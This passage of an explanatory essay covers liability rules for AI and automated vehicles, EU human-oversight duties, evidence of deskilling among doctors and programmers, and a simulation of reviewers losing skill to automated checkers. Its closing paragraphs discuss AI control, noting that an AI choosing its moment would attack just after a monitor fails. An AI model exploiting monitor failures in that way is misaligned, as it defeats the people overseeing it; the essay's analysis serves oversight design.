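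Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, which is close to the Spanish court's reasoning about collision-avoidance equipment. Mistakes by a third party, such as a pilot or driver, do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that person. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that legal requirements caused the defect. But if it controls software updates, it may be liable for a defect that arises later from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

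Victims also get help proving their claims. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. According to Htin, courts must also apply a presumption for technically complex products when the victim has great difficulty explaining how the AI caused the harm. The victim must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

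Liability could make companies more reluctant to share safety information. Emanuilov raised this concern about a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court on implanted heart devices. The court held that if some devices in a series have a potential defect, judges may treat every device in it as defective. The claims had followed the manufacturer's own warnings, so Emanuilov worried that companies would keep quiet about small risks. The Air France judgment, by contrast, gives companies a reason to disclose risks, since one of Airbus's faults was its slowness to inform airlines.

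Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving system is driving. This covers offences such as speeding or running a red light. Responsibility moves to the company that obtained the authorisation, which can face regulatory penalties. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by the car's automated driving and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the 2024 Act's full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

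The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed for this passes. The user is then legally responsible for the driving again. The user must hold a driving licence, but the Act does not require recent practice. Someone who has hardly driven for a year could have to take over in difficult conditions and be liable for the result as an ordinary driver.

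## What the record means for human oversight of AI

The European Union's AI Act has a gap similar to the one in Britain's law on self-driving cars. It requires competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it sets no rules for how they should stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

### What the law asks of overseers

A pilot must normally follow a collision warning, whereas the AI Act requires that people be able to reject what a high-risk AI system tells them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, makes the provider design the system so that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate:

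- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

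The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must suspend use of the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither duty applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October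 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The amending law also changed the Act's general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. AI literacy would not solve the problem of lost skill, because a doctor can understand an AI system well and still become worse at working without it.

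Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers keep their competence when AI performs the routine work, or how to check that they could manage if an automated component failed. A regulator could read "necessary competence" in Article 26 as including the ability to work unaided, but a deployer could read it as requiring only a training course before first use.

European data-protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having a person merely approve the result may not be enough to avoid the restriction. The court did not say how often that person would have to disagree with the score.

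American laws tend to cover one use at a time. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". A California law in force since January 2025 lets health insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a qualified health professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary. Both laws put a person in charge, but neither requires evidence that the person catches the system's mistakes.

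### The case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, but the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Oversight rules then do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and blame the official overseeing it when something goes wrong.

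How often people overrule a machine does not show whether their oversight works, because that depends on whether they overrule it when it is wrong. In the earlier cases, Polish clerks reportedly changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Judges in Virginia rejected most of their tool's recommendations, but researchers found no sign that they were correcting its errors about risk.

Green proposes that an agency should first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system until it received democratic approval. Green does not want governments to remove the person and trust the algorithm.

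One reply is that Green asks too much of a single official. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports while a developer watches for falling accuracy and a compliance officer follows up complaints. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. At a minimum, people must be able to take over when the AI fails. Detecting its errors is harder, and it is harder still for the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. But they share much of Green's concern, and warn that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

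Requiring agencies to test oversight before relying on it is sensible but hard to put into practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system well enough. The history of automation also shows a weakness in Green's proposal. An agency would gather its evidence before adopting the system, from officials who had learned the work without it. Even if they passed easily, their successors might fail the same test five years later, so a single approval cannot guard against a loss of skill that the system itself causes.

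### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss is the disputed colonoscopy study, in which doctors used a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. The aid marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. No law required the centres to use it; they were taking part in a trial that randomly switched the AI on for some days and off for others.

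The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

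Days were chosen at random only after the AI had arrived, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have affected this comparison. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. The later patients were somewhat younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower in the raw figures and 31% lower after adjusting for age and sex. The researchers could not adjust properly for why patients came, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

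Sceptics stress that other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it seems for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the main result, although the number varied so much between patients that chance could explain the drop. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, which stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Less attentive doctors might miss small growths first, since advanced adenomas tend to be larger and easier to see, but the advanced ones matter more to patients.

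Another reason for doubt is that doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without the AI after it arrived. A skill built up over decades should not fade in three months with that much practice. If the AI did cause the drop, it seems more likely to have changed the doctors' habits or attention than their ability. They may have come to expect the software's marks and searched less thoroughly without them.

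Eye-tracking research gives this explanation some support. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they used AI. But that study measured viewing with the AI on, so it does not show that the habit persists when the AI is off.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study more favourably in a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors may turn their attention elsewhere, for example to exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital does not preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or misleading. They do not show that the Polish doctors did anything better than before, so their interpretation remains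 a possibility.

Other evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and co-authors, reports a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a randomised trial in which this kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less obvious that doctors would come to depend on it. It also cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. Budzyń and his co-authors, replying to the letters, called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

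They also raised a problem for those trials. If using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Researchers could avoid this by also including doctors who never use the AI.

### Programmers who learn and supervise with AI

The evidence of never-skilling is more direct for programmers than for doctors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

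Programmers who handed the whole task to the assistant learned little, while those who asked for explanations or checked their own understanding learned more. This suggests that a rule against AI during training would be too broad. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more might have done so anyway. Gan and Gan note that the experiment is about how people form a skill and does not measure whether they lose one over several years.

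Supervising AI agents could also give programmers less practice than writing code. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with experienced developers who took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Agents also ask for permission so often that some users stop reading the requests. An organisation could truthfully report that a person had approved every step, even though nobody had examined most of them.

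### How a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. Their percentages come from a simulation, so they illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real workplace.

In the model, reviewers combine what an untrained person would notice, their own trained skill, and the checker's report. Each source of evidence has a numerical strength, and the strengths add up. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the share of errors they catch is:

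detection = Φ(√(baseline + skill + checker) − 1.645)

With a very good checker, of strength 16, the organisation ends up keeping human skill of only 0.48. Adding the baseline of 0.25 gives a total of 16.73. The share of errors that reviewers catch is Φ(√total − 1.645), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value and 1.645 is the value that corresponds to 5% false alarms. With the checker working, this is Φ(4.09 − 1.645), or 99.3%. When the checker fails, the total drops to 0.73 and reviewers catch 21.5% of errors.

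The table shows what happens after a long period in which the checker has worked:

| Checker's strength | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation lets skill decline because skill adds little while the checker works. With the best checker, one more unit of skill would raise detection from 99.3% to 99.5%. When the checker fails, the same unit would raise it from 21.5% to about 37%, but failures are rare and training costs money every period.

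Buying the best checker makes sense for the organisation in the simulation, which foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every error it misses. Over a long history that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest, but the danger is concentrated in the first few periods of a failure.

A regulator who cares about those periods could set a minimum level of skill. Requiring the organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors without its checker at any time would raise its costs by about 15% with the best checker and not at all with the other two. Liability might not achieve the same result. Organisations that bear only part of the harm keep even less skill, so making them pay for all of it would help, but they may still keep less than the regulator would require.

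The result depends on people and the checker being substitutes. If a good checker makes expert judgement more valuable, for instance by flagging cases that only an expert can settle, the organisation may have reason to keep more skill. The model also assumes that the organisation knows when the checker has failed. Staff who still trusted a failed checker would not know to start training.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

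An organisation can promise to retrain people when its AI fails, but those people have to make decisions before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the organisation would need at the start.

Suppose that the work requires a skill level of 1, that people lose 10% of their skill each period without practice, and that new training first helps four periods after the failure. Staff who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they are below the requirement for three of the four decisions they must make alone. To be at 1 for the last of these decisions, they must start at:

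1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

They therefore need 37% more skill than the work requires. This margin grows quickly if training takes longer to help. If training first helped after eight periods, skill would decline seven times before then, and staff would have to start with 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times the skill the work requires.

The organisation needs a smaller reserve if trained people are already due to arrive, if the failure ends sooner, or if working by hand during the failure restores skill. The 10% is only an example. Nobody can yet calculate a real reserve for a hospital or a software company, because researchers have not established how quickly people who review AI output lose the ability to do the work unaided.

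### Which remedies carry over

The easiest protection may be to design systems that don't need a person ready to take over. Bainbridge's advice to automate the response to very fast failures also applies to many AI systems, which act too quickly for a person to step in. An organisation can instead use a second automated checker, delay the decision or suspend the service. American railways follow a similar principle when they let a train run at reduced speed after its automatic braking fails. But a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first system. Two AI models that rely on the same wrong reference material could approve the same error.

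People can also become more cautious during a failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation, detection with the least skilled staff rises from 21.5% to 50.6% when reviewers accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. A hospital might accept that many false alarms for a day, but probably not for a month.

Required practice is a more familiar remedy. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts, and airline pilots must make a minimum number of landings. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work or simulation with the AI switched off, and to audit doctors' results with and without AI separately. But the doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on many days and still found fewer adenomas. If the AI caused that drop, time without it is not enough, and doctors may also need feedback on what they missed.

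If the AI does improve detection, doctors who practise without it for a day give that day's patients worse care for the benefit of future patients. Practising on old recordings with known answers would avoid this, although doctors cannot learn to steer the camera from a recording.

Unaided tests probably carry over best, because they directly measure what a hospital or agency needs to know. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that experts have otherwise verified, then measuring how many the reviewers find with and without the AI. The test must also count false alarms, or someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Scoring the AI alone on the same cases can help reveal automation bias. If people with the AI do worse than combining their evidence with the AI's should allow, they may be deferring to it when they know better, or they and the AI may be noticing the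 same things.

Such tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, an organisation could tell reviewers who catch half of all errors from reviewers who catch 90%. But it could not detect a loss of skill from one period to the next without pooling the results of many people or waiting longer between tests. Planted errors also test only whether people can find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

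Requiring reasons only for overrides is a riskier remedy, because it makes agreeing with the AI the easier choice. People can also satisfy a weak requirement with a stock phrase, as judges did in Kentucky, where they still departed from roughly half of the recommendations. It would be better to ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the AI. People could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's, because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, they are more likely to agree with an answer they see first. That takes extra time but gives them practice.

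A regulator could also hand work over to an AI in stages. Suppose a state approves a trial in which an AI prescribes treatments from a short list for a mild skin condition, without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, they check a sample every week.

Starting with a low-risk condition and a short list is sensible, but the stages can reveal only fairly common mistakes. If one prescription in 100 were seriously wrong, there would still be a 37% chance of finding no such mistake among the first 100 patients. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of finding none among 500. The stages also test the AI more than its reviewers, who get less practice as the trial succeeds. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the weekly sample would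 show whether the physicians still notice them.

### Where AI is different

Most of the machines that earlier laws required do one narrow task. A collision-avoidance system tells a crew to climb or descend, and investigators can later establish whether that was right. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI systems produce long texts and code for tasks that often have no single correct answer. Agents also carry out many steps faster than anyone can review them. Practice requirements are harder to write for such work, because a law can require pilots to make three landings but can't specify three typical tasks for a general-purpose assistant.

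People sometimes disagree about the right answer. Virginia's judges were lenient to young offenders with high risk scores, probably because they considered young people less to blame. A test with planted errors could show whether a judge notices a wrong conviction record, but not whether a sentence is just. Oversight of such decisions therefore has to include a way for the people affected to challenge them.

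AI systems also change faster. Train drivers took a month or more to learn where an automatic braking system would step in, and could then use that knowledge for years. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may fail in different situations. Gaube and colleagues add that a system can become less accurate without any update, because the cases it handles have changed. Overseers therefore need regular retraining on the system itself, as well as practice in the underlying work. A test result from before an update may no longer show how well the person and the AI work together.

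Oversight is hardest when the AI is better at the task than the person overseeing it. Suppose the AI makes five mistakes in 100 cases. Its overseer corrects three of them but also overrules 5% of the 95 correct answers, which adds almost five mistakes and brings the total to nearly seven. The overseer would have to overrule fewer than about 3% of the correct answers to reduce the number of mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in experiments, people combined with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, though most of those experiments used older and simpler systems.

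Aviation regulators forbid pilots to manoeuvre against a collision warning, whereas the AI Act protects the overseer's power to overrule the AI. That power is easier to defend where the AI's rare mistakes are much worse than the overseer's, or where the overseer knows something the AI does not, than for routine predictions that the AI makes more accurately. A lawmaker could let the overseer stop or delay an action freely but require a second opinion before replacing the AI's answer with a different one. This resembles the European rule for pilots, who may decline to follow a collision warning if doing so would endanger the aircraft but may not manoeuvre the opposite way.

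Human skill also matters for guarding against an AI that might cause harm deliberately, which is the aim of a field called AI control. In one arrangement, a weaker but trusted model flags suspicious actions by a stronger one, and people audit a limited number of them. Gan and Gan note that such plans assume an audit always reveals an attack. The protection therefore weakens if the auditors lose skill, even when the trusted model and the number of audits stay the same. An AI that could choose when to attack would do so just after the monitor failed. In the simulation, staff with the best checker miss 78.5% of errors just after it fails.

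To catch 99% of errors while the monitor is down, with 5% false alarms, people would need a skill level of about 15.5, six times what the organisation with the middling checker keeps. Training alone is unlikely to close so large a gap, so the organisation would also need a way to hold back the AI's actions until the monitor was working again.
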